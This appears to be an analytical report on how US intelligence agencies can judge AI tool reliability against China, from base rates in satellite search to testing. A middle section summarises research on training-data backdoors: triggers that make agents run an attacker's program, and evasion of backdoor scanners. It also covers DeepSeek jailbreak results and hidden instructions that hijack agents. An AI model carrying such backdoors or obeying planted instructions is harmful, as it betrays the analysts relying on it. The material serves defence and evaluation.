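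Suppose a right answer brings a benefit of 1, a wrong answer does harm of 99, and checking an answer takes effort equivalent to 0.1. With this check available, a tool is worth having if it is right more than 10% of the time, compared with 99% when nobody could check. But the agency should skip the check only if the tool is right more than about 99.9% of the time.

Real reviewers miss some errors. If the reviewer in this example catches only nine in ten, the tool has to be right about 92% of the time to be worth using, up from 10% with a perfect reviewer, because each missed error still causes a loss of 99. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking, would raise the figure further. Where errors are very harmful, an agency should care more about how many errors the check catches than about how little time or money it takes.

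The probability p also has to apply to the specific answer the analyst is considering. A tool that is right about 95% of Chinese purchasing notices may be right about a much smaller share of the unusual ones, which are often the ones analysts care about.

Finally, the agency may lose something by ignoring the tool, and people who argue for adopting AI quickly are largely arguing that this loss is big. If the agency loses D by going without an answer, the threshold for unchecked use falls to (C − D)/(B + C). With a benefit of 1, a harm of 99 and a D of 9, it drops from 99% to 90%.

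### Why most alerts for a rare target are false

Suppose an agency divides its satellite imagery into 1,000,000 tiles, of which 100 contain a missile site. Its software detects 95% of the sites and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other tiles. It therefore flags 95 tiles that contain a site and about 1,000 that don't, so only about 9% of the flagged tiles contain a site.

Overall accuracy is a poor requirement for a search tool. This software classifies 99.9% of the tiles correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would classify 99.99% correctly and find no missiles.

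*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) gives the general formula. Precision is the share of alerts that are real. If π is the share of tiles that contain a target, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Precision depends on how common the target is, so it can change from one set of images to another even if the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same. With 1,000 missile sites among the million tiles instead of 100, about 49% of the same software's alerts would be correct.

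When only 9% of alerts are real, acting on an alert without checking it makes sense only if the harm from acting on a false one is less than about a tenth of the benefit from acting on a real one. Ordering another photograph might meet that test, but reporting a new missile site to the Pentagon wouldn't.

The software can still save a lot of work if people review its alerts. At a minute per tile, reviewing the 1,095 alerts would take about 18 hours, while reviewing every tile would take more than 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work for one person. But people who reviewed only the alerts would not see the five sites the software missed.

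For half of the alerts to be real, the developers would have to cut the false alarms from 1,000 to 95, or about one for every 10,500 tiles. Finding more sites would hardly help, because even if the software found all 100 and raised the same number of false alarms, only about 9% of its alerts would be real, as before.

Attacks on Taiwan would be much rarer than missile sites. A tool that gave a daily verdict on whether an attack was coming would give about 3,650 verdicts in ten years. If China attacked on one of those days, a tool with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would give three or four false warnings and at most one true one.

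Nobody could measure the tool's detection rate directly either, because there has been no Chinese invasion of Taiwan to test it on. *Applying Deep Learning to Anomaly Detection of Russian Satellite Activity* (2025), a study of satellite movements before military action, has the same shortage of real cases and proposes using military exercises instead. Exercises could show whether a tool can detect ships and troops gathering, but they are less useful for testing whether it can tell an exercise from an invasion, which is harder.

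### The University of Missouri's search for missile sites

Marcum, Davis and colleagues at the University of Missouri ran a real search of this kind, described in *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (2017). They searched about 88,640 square kilometres along China's south-eastern coast, opposite Taiwan, using a neural network trained on commercial satellite pictures of 94 sites elsewhere in the country.

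The software cut the region into 19.7 million overlapping images and flagged 9,278 of them. A second program grouped neighbouring detections into 2,079 candidate locations. The candidates included 15 of the 16 missile sites that the researchers could confirm in the region, but fewer than 1% of the candidates were real missile sites.

Four people who had never analysed satellite imagery then accepted or rejected each candidate on the list. They took 42 minutes on average. Each found between 11 and 15 of the sites and wrongly accepted at most one other location. Three students with about 700 hours of imagery experience each, who had searched the region by eye, found between 12 and 15 sites but needed about 57 hours on average for an area of the same size. The novices with software were 81 times faster and about as accurate.

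That comparison leaves out roughly 13 hours of computer processing, though computer time is much cheaper than an analyst's. It also doesn't show the large difference between reviewers. The weakest novice rejected four real sites that the software had shown them, while two people with more experience accepted all 15.

All six reviewers missed the same remaining site because they never saw it. The neural network had detected it with 99.999% confidence, but in only one image, and the grouping program discarded isolated detections as probable noise. The agency in the tile example wouldn't have found a fault like this by testing only its neural network, so its reliability requirement should cover every step between the satellite picture and the analyst.

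The total of 16 sites may also be too low. The researchers started from a public list of only 14 sites in the region, and the students found the other two by eye. Any site that every searcher missed would be left out of the total, so it would not be counted as a miss.

In *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites*, Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020) searched the same coast again with a better network. The network alone found all 16 sites, with 338 false alarms. They then added detectors for parts of a site, such as launch pads, missiles and launcher vehicles. One way of combining the detectors still found all 16 sites and cut the false alarms to 39. Another cut them to 11 but missed one site.

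An agency can choose between these versions by comparing the effort of a check with the harm a miss could do. The 2017 reviewers spent little more than a second on each candidate, so checking 28 extra false alarms would take them about half a minute. A missed air-defence site could get a pilot killed, so the version that finds all 16 is the better choice. The choice would be harder if each check needed a new satellite photograph. Either version would probably do worse somewhere else, because the researchers tried more than 200 combinations and chose the ones that scored best on these same 16 sites.

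### What newer systems do outside the laboratory

Some of the best recent evidence on how well test scores predict performance in use comes from a satellite service that detects waves travelling below the surface of the sea. *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes the service's software, which searches radar images for these internal solitary waves and sends alerts to experts. About one image in 20 contains such a wave.

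The service's developers had tested its older model on equal numbers of images with and without waves, and 79% of its alerts were real, but in operation only 19% were. The rarity of the waves explains most of the fall. The balanced test implies a false-alarm rate of about 25%. At that rate, when only one image in 20 contains a wave, about 17% of alerts would be real.

The developers then built a better model and tested it on images in which waves were as rare as they are at sea. In that test, 93% of its alerts were real and it found 83% of the waves. When the service used the model in July and August 2026, 79% of its alerts were real and it found 67% of the waves. This second fall happened because the model was worse at telling waves from other patterns in new images. Rarity wasn't the cause, since waves were more common among the images that experts reviewed than in the test. An agency that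 needs 80% of alerts to be real in daily use should therefore require well over 80% in the test.

The service can tolerate missed waves because its satellite passes over the same places every 12 days and its staff rerun each improved model on the whole archive. It set a minimum detection rate of 80% and otherwise concentrated on reducing false alarms, which waste experts' time. An agency looking for Chinese missiles might instead put detection ahead of reducing false alarms. Marcum and colleagues note that armies routinely move modern launchers from site to site, so a launcher missed on one pass may be gone by the next.

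Looking again also helps only when a tool has missed something by chance. Every model that Pinelo and colleagues tried missed the same 34 waves in their development data. China would want to disguise its launchers so that models consistently miss them too.

Ramirez (2026), in *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*, reports that a model recognised fine details of military vehicles in radar images with 98% accuracy. Such details matter for telling similar vehicles apart, such as a T-72 and a T-90. But the benchmark consists of pictures of targets, so the score doesn't measure how often the model would raise a false alarm over thousands of square kilometres of farmland.

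NGA publishes less about its own tools. Its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says that Maven, NGA's system for detecting objects in imagery and video, has improved accuracy "to meet or exceed human detection", but gives no error rates. Officials have been more specific about labour. Frank Whitworth, who led NGA in 2025, said that 20 people using Maven tools had matched the performance of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war (Breaking Defense, 2025). If that is accurate, B is very large, but the comparison doesn't help to estimate p.

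An agency could use these results to write a requirement for a missile-site search that is specific enough to test. It could require the complete system to show analysts at least 95% of the sites on one-metre colour imagery of south-eastern China, with no more than one false alarm per 1,000 tiles. An analyst would have to accept each alert before it left the office. Another agency could dispute any of these figures.

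### The case for moving quickly

CIA Director John Ratcliffe gave the fullest public argument for accepting more risk on June 30, 2026. Ratcliffe (2026), in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, didn't set it out as a formal argument, but it has five premises:

1. AI and other new technologies are changing at an astonishing pace, even by the standards of the year before.
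2. The CIA used to buy technology too slowly to keep up. A purchase could take 24 months and the security assessment at least nine more, by which time the product was out of date.
3. Adversaries are working to steal and exploit American advances, and the country that makes the best use of technology will determine the global future. Waiting therefore has a cost.
4. No risk-free approach exists, so an agency that waits for one will wait for ever.
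5. The CIA can take "smart risks", experiment and correct its course as it goes.

The CIA director concluded that the agency has to move fast, with people still making the decisions. This continued a promise he made at his confirmation in early 2025 to make the CIA less averse to risk, above all in competing with China, according to The Record's *CIA chief highlights major shifts in agency’s tech approach*.

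The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy also says that moving too slowly is now riskier than moving imperfectly, according to The Cipher Brief. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) attributes NSPM-11 to a growing view in the White House that security agencies adopt AI too slowly. Pierson makes the same case for imagery. She considers software that detects objects and changes in images mature, and blames the agencies' habits, accountability rules and purchasing for the fact that analysts still do most of the searching by hand.

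The second premise is hard to dispute, because AI models have improved so much since 2023 that a purchase taking three years would now deliver a model few people would choose to use. But part of the old delay was a security assessment, which helps keep secrets from leaking. Ratcliffe said the CIA aimed to complete most acquisitions within six months, without saying whether that includes the assessment. He also said the agency had made nearly 400 acquisitions in six months, but not how many of the products worked well.

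The fourth premise is true. The threshold, C/(B + C), is below 100% whenever a right answer has any value, so an agency that insists on perfection before using a tool is asking for too much. But it doesn't follow that any particular risk is worth taking. An agency that needs 99% reliability can reject a tool that is right 90% of the time without demanding perfection.

The argument depends most on the fifth premise, which is true of some uses and false of others. An agency can correct its course only if it notices the error in time. That is realistic when a tool missorts documents, but much less so when a president ignores preparations for war because of a mistaken assessment.

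Ratcliffe's assurance that people will still decide helps only if they can tell a good answer from a bad one. The Pentagon may be giving people a different role. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that under the Pentagon's revised principles, AI would initiate action while a human monitors it, whereas now a human takes the first step. A monitor has to catch a mistake before it takes effect, so the check has to be fast as well as easy.

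### What an unreliable tool costs

The main reply to Ratcliffe is that unreliable tools also waste time and lose advantage. If a correct summary saves 10 minutes and a wrong one wastes 40, an office using 100 summaries saves a net 500 minutes at 90% accuracy but loses 250 at 75%. An office that adopted the less accurate tool a year early would have worked more slowly for that year.

Imagery search can go wrong in the same way. Cannaday and colleagues calculate that a detector with 99% accuracy, scanning small overlapping images, would make about 88,000 errors over 10,000 square kilometres. They warn that so many errors cause "error fatigue" and turn analysts against machine help. An agency that rushes the release of a bad first version might then find it harder to persuade its staff to try a good later one.

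Improving reliability needn't take long. Pinelo and colleagues found that they could cut their older model's false alarms from 26,472 to 6,193 without retraining it, by raising the score required for an alert. This also reduced the share of waves it found from 96% to 82%.

Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official who now works for a security company, told The Cipher Brief that the Pentagon's biggest obstacle is the gap between a prototype and "trusted operational use". Tools get stuck there for lack of clean data, secure systems, auditable records and clear accountability. Estes also thinks that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster. The two views are compatible because buying a tool quickly gains little if users don't trust it enough to use it.

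Pierson likewise observes that agencies have little doctrine on what to do with a machine's confidence scores, so they check everything by hand. A written requirement could therefore speed up adoption. If analysts knew for which uses a 90% score was enough, they could stop treating every output as equally doubtful.

She also says that agencies often hold AI to a higher standard than human analysts. The Missouri students, searching without software, missed between one and four of the 16 sites, so an agency that rejected a search tool for missing one site would be holding it to a standard the students did not meet. The comparison is limited, though, because several analysts may miss different sites and make up for one another's mistakes, while every copy of a model tends to miss the same ones.

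The case for adopting a tool quickly is strongest for translation triage. Most errors do little harm, the agency can keep the documents that the tool ranks low and have linguists sample them, and every month of delay leaves more Chinese material unread. The case is also strong for imagery search of fixed sites, as long as people review the alerts and the agency doesn't assume that areas without alerts are empty.

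The case for caution is stronger for key judgments. To check a machine's draft properly, an analyst has to redo much of the work, so the draft may save little time, and a mistake that gets through can do great harm. An agency could still move quickly on trials. For example, a model could draft judgments that analysts compare with their own but don't send to policymakers.

Both arguments are persuasive for a tool that warns of an attack on Taiwan. Even a few extra hours of warning could be valuable, so going without a useful tool might do great harm. But a false warning could also do great harm, and there may be no second chance after a missed attack. An agency could reasonably adopt an imperfect tool early to give analysts an additional reason to look, provided the agency doesn't reduce its existing watch when the tool gives no warning.

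## Checking for Chinese interference in models and data

Ordinary accuracy tests are unlikely to expose a careful saboteur, so an agency has to check for foreign interference separately. China could interfere with a model's training, plant false material for a finished model to read, or steal secrets from an AI tool. Researchers have shown in experiments that many of these attacks work, but there is much less public evidence that China has carried them out.

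| Threat | What researchers have shown | What is publicly known about China |
|---|---|---|
| A backdoor planted through training data | It works in small and medium-sized models | No known case |
| Slant absorbed from state media | Chinese state text is in training data and can shift a model's answers | The state directs the media, but there is no evidence that it does so to influence AI |
| Censorship in Chinese-made models | DeepSeek's models repeat official narratives more often than American ones | Chinese regulations require companies to restrict political content |
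| Hidden instructions in documents | Many AI agents follow them | No known case against US intelligence |
| Break-ins and theft | AI tools make hacking faster | US officials suspect Chinese hackers of several break-ins but have not formally accused China |

### Backdoors planted in training data

Data poisoning means planting material in training data to change how the resulting model behaves. Developers train language models on huge amounts of public web text, which anyone can add to. Poisoning can create a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. A model with a backdoor might summarise thousands of Chinese documents correctly but leave out missile contracts whenever a certain phrase appears.

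Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would be an enormous amount for a large model. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to teach each model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

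The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text didn't weaken the attack, even though the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text. An agency therefore can't assume that a model is safe because its developer trained it on a vast amount of data.

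However, producing gibberish is a simple behaviour and easy to notice. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could make a leading model secretly send out data. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant.

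Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, published a year later. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on partly poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The poison was meant to make an agent download and run an attacker's program when it encountered a trigger. The more effective of the two triggers was a file path containing a company's name, which would occur naturally on that company's computers.

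With this trigger, the largest agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test requests. Without a trigger, the poisoned agents almost never produced it. They also scored about as well as clean models on ordinary tests, so an agency that tested only for accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

The attack worked better on larger models, which is a bad sign for the much larger ones that agencies buy. But its highest dose was 100 million poisoned tokens, or 0.1% of 100 billion, far more than the roughly 420,000 in the earlier study's 250 documents. The attack still sometimes worked with about 500,000 poisoned tokens.

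Later training on clean data may or may not remove a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training, in which a model learns which of two answers people prefer, switched off a backdoor the researchers had planted during fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues gave their agents the same kind of training, and the largest agent's success rate fell only from 92.0% to 91.3%. The two experiments planted the poison at different stages and taught different behaviours, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. An agency shouldn't rely on its own fine-tuning to remove a backdoor.

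### Scanning a finished model

IARPA started a programme called TrojAI in 2020 to find backdoors in models somebody else had trained. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how testers trained some models with backdoors and some without, and research teams wrote software to tell them apart. The testers then ran the software on models the teams had never seen.

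The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters, or weights, without running the model. It is fast but much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards from a model's behaviour to reconstruct the trigger. It takes much more computing but was arguably more successful, especially on larger models.

In a 2024 test on language models, the best detectors from four teams separated poisoned models from clean ones perfectly. However, the testers had included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When they tried the same detectors on 12 models with weaker backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. Weaker backdoors had made little difference in an earlier test on question-answering models. But a saboteur might be content with a weak backdoor, because an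 intelligence tool answers so many questions that even a rare failure will happen eventually.

The programme also found that clean models develop weaknesses of their own, which the researchers call natural trojans. For example, a model might learn to recognise cows by the grass they usually stand on. Such shortcuts cause false alarms in the detectors, and an adversary can exploit them without tampering with the model.

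TrojAI didn't test AI agents, or any model with more than about seven billion parameters. Its final report calls large language models an unsolved security challenge, partly because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase.

Newer scanners have similar trouble. One of them, Trigger-in-the-Haystack, lets a model write freely and searches the output for traces of a trigger the model has memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests this idea on a backdoor activated by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 free outputs was related to the backdoor. The paper's own method, which compares the suspect model with a second one, made that output stand out, but it wouldn't have activated the backdoor. A saboteur could likewise use a subject such as Taiwan as the trigger, leaving no fixed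 phrase for a scanner to find.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method for reading backdoor triggers directly from a model's weights. The method named part of the correct trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. Khilar then trained eight models to defeat the method. Their weights still contained signs of the trigger, but the method no longer ranked it first overall. A scanner whose workings are public therefore gives weaker protection against an intelligence service that can practise evading it.

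To use these scans, an agency also needs the model's weights, which a company that sells access to a commercial model may refuse to hand over. In that case, the agency has to rely on the company's own scan or require in the contract that its testers get access. If a scan finds a backdoor, replacing the model is usually safest. Reese and colleagues consider removing a backdoor completely to be an unsolved problem, because nobody can be sure that a repaired model is clean.

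Provenance records help where scanning is weak. They show who trained a model, on what data, and who has modified it since. ICD 505 already requires agencies to track where a model came from. An agency can also record a digital fingerprint of the weights when the model arrives and check later that nobody has changed them. These records can reveal an unknown supplier or a swapped file, but they can't rule out deceptive web pages in the training data. Even a list of respectable sources is no guarantee. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia.

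Agencies can also give the same documents to models from different developers and look into any disagreement. This would catch a backdoor in one of the models but would miss one that all of them had picked up from the same poisoned web pages.

### Slant from Chinese state media

A model can also absorb China's official line without any secret attack. Chinese state media publish a great deal of text for free, other sites copy it, and developers collect it with the rest of their training data. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced this process through a series of studies in *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature*.

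Researchers began with about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had either scripted for newspapers or distributed through an official study app. They then searched a large public collection of training text for documents that shared long runs of words with these articles. They found 3.1 million, which is 1.64% of the collection's Chinese-language documents and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share was up to 24%.

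The researchers tested the effect of such text by giving an open model, Llama 2, extra training on different sets of Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on similar subjects and from similar dates had a smaller effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles the model answered that China is a democratic country.

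The researchers couldn't inspect the training data of commercial models, so they asked those models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine people compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50%, the rate expected by chance.

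Part of this gap may exist because people who write in Chinese tend to be more favorable to China, whether or not the state influences what they write. State influence is also a plausible cause, because scripted articles moved the model further than other news did in the Llama 2 experiment. Waight and colleagues think this influence has so far been unintentional, but warn that governments now have a reason to attempt it deliberately.

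Solomon Messing, who co-wrote the original study, repeated its tests on newer models and found the same slant. Every model he tested still gave more pro-government answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The newer models also completed distinctive state-media phrases much more often than the older ones.

An analyst who reads Chinese might query a tool in Chinese, and would then get the more slanted answer. A simple check is to ask in both Chinese and English and compare the answers, but this misses slant present in both. Messing found that the Chinese-made model DeepSeek V4 Pro was overwhelmingly favourable to China in English as well.

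Developers who want to remove state media from training data would have to do more than block official websites, because only 12% of the matching documents that Waight and colleagues found came from a known government or news site. Better lists of state media will help somewhat. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) presents a collection of 118 million state media articles that developers could compare with their own data. But text matching finds copied wording more easily than the same argument in new words.

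These studies used questions about politics, leaders and institutions. They don't show that a model would mistranslate a purchasing notice or miscount missiles because of state media. The danger is greatest when an analyst asks a tool for an interpretation, such as why Beijing dismissed a general or how popular a policy is.

### Models made in China

Chinese-made models raise a further concern because their developers must follow Chinese law. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* explains that Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content in their models. This is the best-documented case of deliberate state policy influencing models' answers about China.

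The US government published its evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, on September 30, 2025. The work came from the AI standards centre at NIST (2025). Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that the centre compared DeepSeek's models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The evaluation has three results that matter to an intelligence agency:

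- DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers that echoed Communist Party narratives. According to iHLS, a security news site, the test used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics.
- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions that pulled them away from the user's task.
- When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, that model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.

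The political answers are consistent with Chinese censorship rules. The other two results show weak security, which could simply mean that DeepSeek put less effort into defences. None of the three is evidence of a backdoor. The evaluation comes from a government that competes with China in AI, and DeepSeek has released newer models since. But Messing later found political slant in DeepSeek V4 Pro too. The standards centre has since applied a similar political test to Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model.

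US intelligence agencies are unlikely to buy directly from DeepSeek, but a supplier could sell them an American product built on a free Chinese model without their knowing. Downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing sites rose by nearly 1,000% between January 2025 and NIST's evaluation. Provenance records are a good check if they go back to the original model and not just to the company that sold the product.

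### False material for a sound model to read

Even a sound model that accurately summarises a forged document will produce a false summary. Generative AI makes forgery easier, since one person can now produce many plausible memos, photographs or recordings.

Software that detects AI-generated material is of limited help in spotting forged documents, because a Chinese official may use AI to draft a genuine memo and a skilled forger may write a false one by hand. A record of who obtained the document, from where, and who has handled it since is more useful because it can reveal a suspicious gap. The record won't help if China planted the forgery where the agency expected to find real documents.

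Decoys have long been used to fool human analysts, and they can also exploit what an imagery model has learned. A person may notice that a fake launcher leaves no tyre tracks, but a model may have learned to recognise missile sites mainly by their road layout, which would be an example of the natural trojans that TrojAI found. China could then build the roads without the missiles, or hide missiles at a site with a different layout. Radar or infrared images can expose a decoy that looks real only in ordinary photographs, but they are less useful against one that also imitates the real object's heat and radar reflection.

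Text can also carry instructions meant for the AI. A language model receives the user's request and the document it is reading as one stream of tokens, so it may follow a sentence in the document as if it were the user's instruction. NIST calls this agent hijacking and warns that an attacker could use it to make an agent send out private data or run malicious code. A human reader might not notice the planted text if, for instance, it is white text on a white page.

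Intelligence tools are unusually exposed to hidden instructions because they read material that an adversary wrote. The agency can limit the damage by giving an AI agent only the permissions it needs. An agent that can read Chinese websites but can't open secret files or send messages can leak little. But hidden instructions could still make it leave one company out of a summary, and limiting its permissions wouldn't prevent that, so someone has to compare a sample of summaries with the original documents.

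Testing helps only if testers keep up with attackers' methods. In its early experiments, NIST found that testers could discover new weaknesses in systems that already resisted known attacks. A tool that passed an earlier test may therefore fail against newer attacks.

### Ten reports from one source

An AI tool might find ten articles reporting that China is moving missiles to a new base. If all ten repeat one planted story, they amount to at most one piece of evidence, but an analyst may take them as strong confirmation.

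A short calculation shows how much this matters. Before seeing the articles, the analyst thinks there is a 10% chance of a move, which is odds of 1 to 9. Each article is three times as likely to appear if the missiles are moving as if they aren't. The rule for updating the odds is

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

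If the ten articles are independent, the analyst multiplies the odds by three ten times, which brings them to 6,561 to 1 and makes the move all but certain. If nine of the articles copied the first, the analyst multiplies by three only once, which gives odds of 1 to 3, or a 25% chance. If China would have planted the story whether or not it was true, the articles are not evidence either way, and the chance remains 10%. If China spreads such stories mainly to draw attention away from somewhere else, the articles should make the analyst less confident that the missiles are moving.

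State influence on other media can be hard to see. *Exposing the obscured influence of state-controlled media via causal inference* examines how quotations spread through the Russian press. When another Russian outlet used a quotation after a state-controlled outlet had, the study estimates that the state outlet's use was the cause in 24.2% of cases. The figure was about the same for Radio Echo Moscow, the study's example of an independent outlet. These figures are for Russia, but the 88% of Chinese state-linked documents that Waight and colleagues found outside known government and news sites suggest a similar problem.

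AI search tools could make the problem of copied stories worse by presenting ten rewritten versions of one story as ten separate results. A good tool would group articles that share wording, quotations or unusual details, and trace each group to its earliest version. This will find most copying, but it will miss articles that a government commissioned separately from the same briefing. BENGAL's research on poor sources includes measuring how far other sources corroborate a claim, which works only if the tool can distinguish corroboration from repetition.

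Analysts need evidence that reaches them by a route China doesn't control. An intercepted message, a new satellite picture and a human source can all help, as long as none depends on the original story. Human sources may become more valuable as public information gets easier to fake. An officer at the new base can report from direct observation whether any missiles have arrived, even if China floods the web with false articles.

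But people are not a perfect check either. The officer may be working for Chinese counterintelligence, may have seen a decoy, or may be passing on something he read online. The analyst has to ask how the officer got his information, just as with the articles. The agency also has to keep the officer's identity out of any tool that might leak it.

### The suspected Chinese break-ins of 2026

The break-in at the CIA and ODNI's unclassified open-source system became public in November 2026. Starks (2026), in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, and DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*, both cite people who said the break-in did not affect classified systems.

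The New York Times reported on December 4 that US officials had become "more confident" that hackers affiliated with China were responsible for the break-in, according to IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026). The officials also linked the hackers to break-ins at the Agriculture Department and at the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that police across the country use.

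By that evening, neither ODNI nor any of the three agencies had publicly said who was responsible, and it was still unclear how serious the break-ins were. China's embassy responded that it opposes the use of cybersecurity issues "to smear China". Reuters could not independently verify the New York Times report. The Jerusalem Post published the Reuters story, *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, under a headline that described the systems as classified. The story itself described them only as "sensitive", and the headline contradicts what sources told Starks and DiMolfetta.

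The hackers reportedly used Artex, an AI hacking tool that a Chinese engineer released in the summer of 2026. The engineer's nationality is weak evidence of who was behind the break-ins, because anyone can use Artex and Microsoft has seen both criminal and state-sponsored groups using it. One of those groups was Salt Typhoon, which the US government has blamed for breaking into American telephone networks. The officials' growing confidence is presumably based on other evidence that they have not published.

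The hackers used AI to break into systems that hold information, and nothing in these accounts suggests that they sabotaged or stole an intelligence agency's AI model. The case still matters for AI tools because a chatbot's records could reveal even more than a list of searches. Analysts tell the chatbot what they want to know and why, and may paste in a draft of their conclusions.

Microsoft said that Artex can go from first exploring a target to having lasting, high-level access "in a matter of minutes". People watching for alarms may not react in time, so an agency has to separate its data in advance to limit what a thief can get by breaking into one system. The agency can keep secret and public material on different networks, give each AI tool only the documents that its users may see, and delete their old questions.

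Separation doesn't stop an employee with proper access, and it weakens each time an agency lets an AI agent search several databases at once. It also doesn't protect the company that made the model. In the same story, Reuters cited a Financial Times report that leading American AI companies were at or just below level 3 on a five-level security scale. A foreign service that stole a model from its developer could search its copy for weaknesses and then use them against any agency running the same model.

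An intruder who can read a system may also be able to change it. None of the accounts suggests that the hackers altered anything. But an open-source system would be a good place to plant false documents, because analysts and their AI tools already rely on its contents. An agency can guard against this by recording a digital fingerprint of each document on arrival and storing the fingerprints on a separate system. This would reveal any later change to a document, but it would not catch a document that was false when it arrived.

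## Testing a model before analysts use it

A model that nobody has tampered with can still perform poorly, so an agency also has to measure how often the model makes mistakes on the kind of work the agency's analysts do. The agencies haven't published how they do this, but any sound test would include the same few steps.

### Building the test

The agency first defines the task precisely enough that two people marking the same answer would give it the same mark. For the purchasing-notice tool, that means listing the facts it must extract, deciding what counts as an error, and deciding whether a blank is better than a wrong entry. The agency should also set the pass mark at this point, because a team that has spent months on a tool may be tempted to accept whatever score it gets.

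Testers then collect past intelligence questions whose answers have since become clear. In 2023, for example, analysts might have asked whether a Chinese missile brigade was moving to a new base, and satellite pictures might have settled the question six months later. The testers give the model only the reports that analysts had in 2023 and ask it the same question. They should include some questions where the right answer was that the evidence couldn't settle the matter. Even so, past questions with known answers are not a fair sample of the work. China's best-kept secrets never come out, so the test can't include them, and it probably makes the model look better at the hardest questions than it is.

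The cases also have to stay out of the model's training data, because a model that has already seen an answer may repeat it. Classified reports are unlikely to be in a commercial model's training data, but the outcome might be there if newspapers covered the brigade's move. Testers can avoid this by choosing questions whose answers never became public or became public only after the model's training ended.

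Testers can also check whether models have memorised test questions by comparing scores on published and unpublished ones. Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, includes both kinds in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, its test of factual knowledge. Across 86 models, the average score on the public questions was 0.2 points lower than on the private ones, on a scale from −100 to 100, so there was no sign that models had memorised the public ones. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation will also use exclusive, unpublished data to grade models in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026).

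A model's score of 85% means little until the agency knows how well analysts do on the same cases. Testers should give the same files to analysts working without AI, then mark all the answers without knowing who or what produced them. They need several analysts because experts can differ widely. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) cites an experiment in which 29 research teams analysed the same dataset to answer the same question. Their estimates ranged from an 11% fall in the odds of the outcome to almost a threefold rise. Another group of analysts should do the work with the tool, since that is how the agency will use it.

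Finally, the agency repeats the test on the classified system. That system may run an older version of the model, search different documents, lack web access, or limit the computing used for each answer. Any of these differences could change the score.

### Repeated runs and machine marking

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so testers should ask more than once. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a data analysis test with 80 tasks and five attempts at each. Its scoring method, pass^5, counts a task as correct only if the model gets it right all five times. A model with an independent 90% chance of being right on each attempt would score only 59%. Pass^5 is a good measure for a tool that many analysts will use, because two people who ask the same question should get the same answer.

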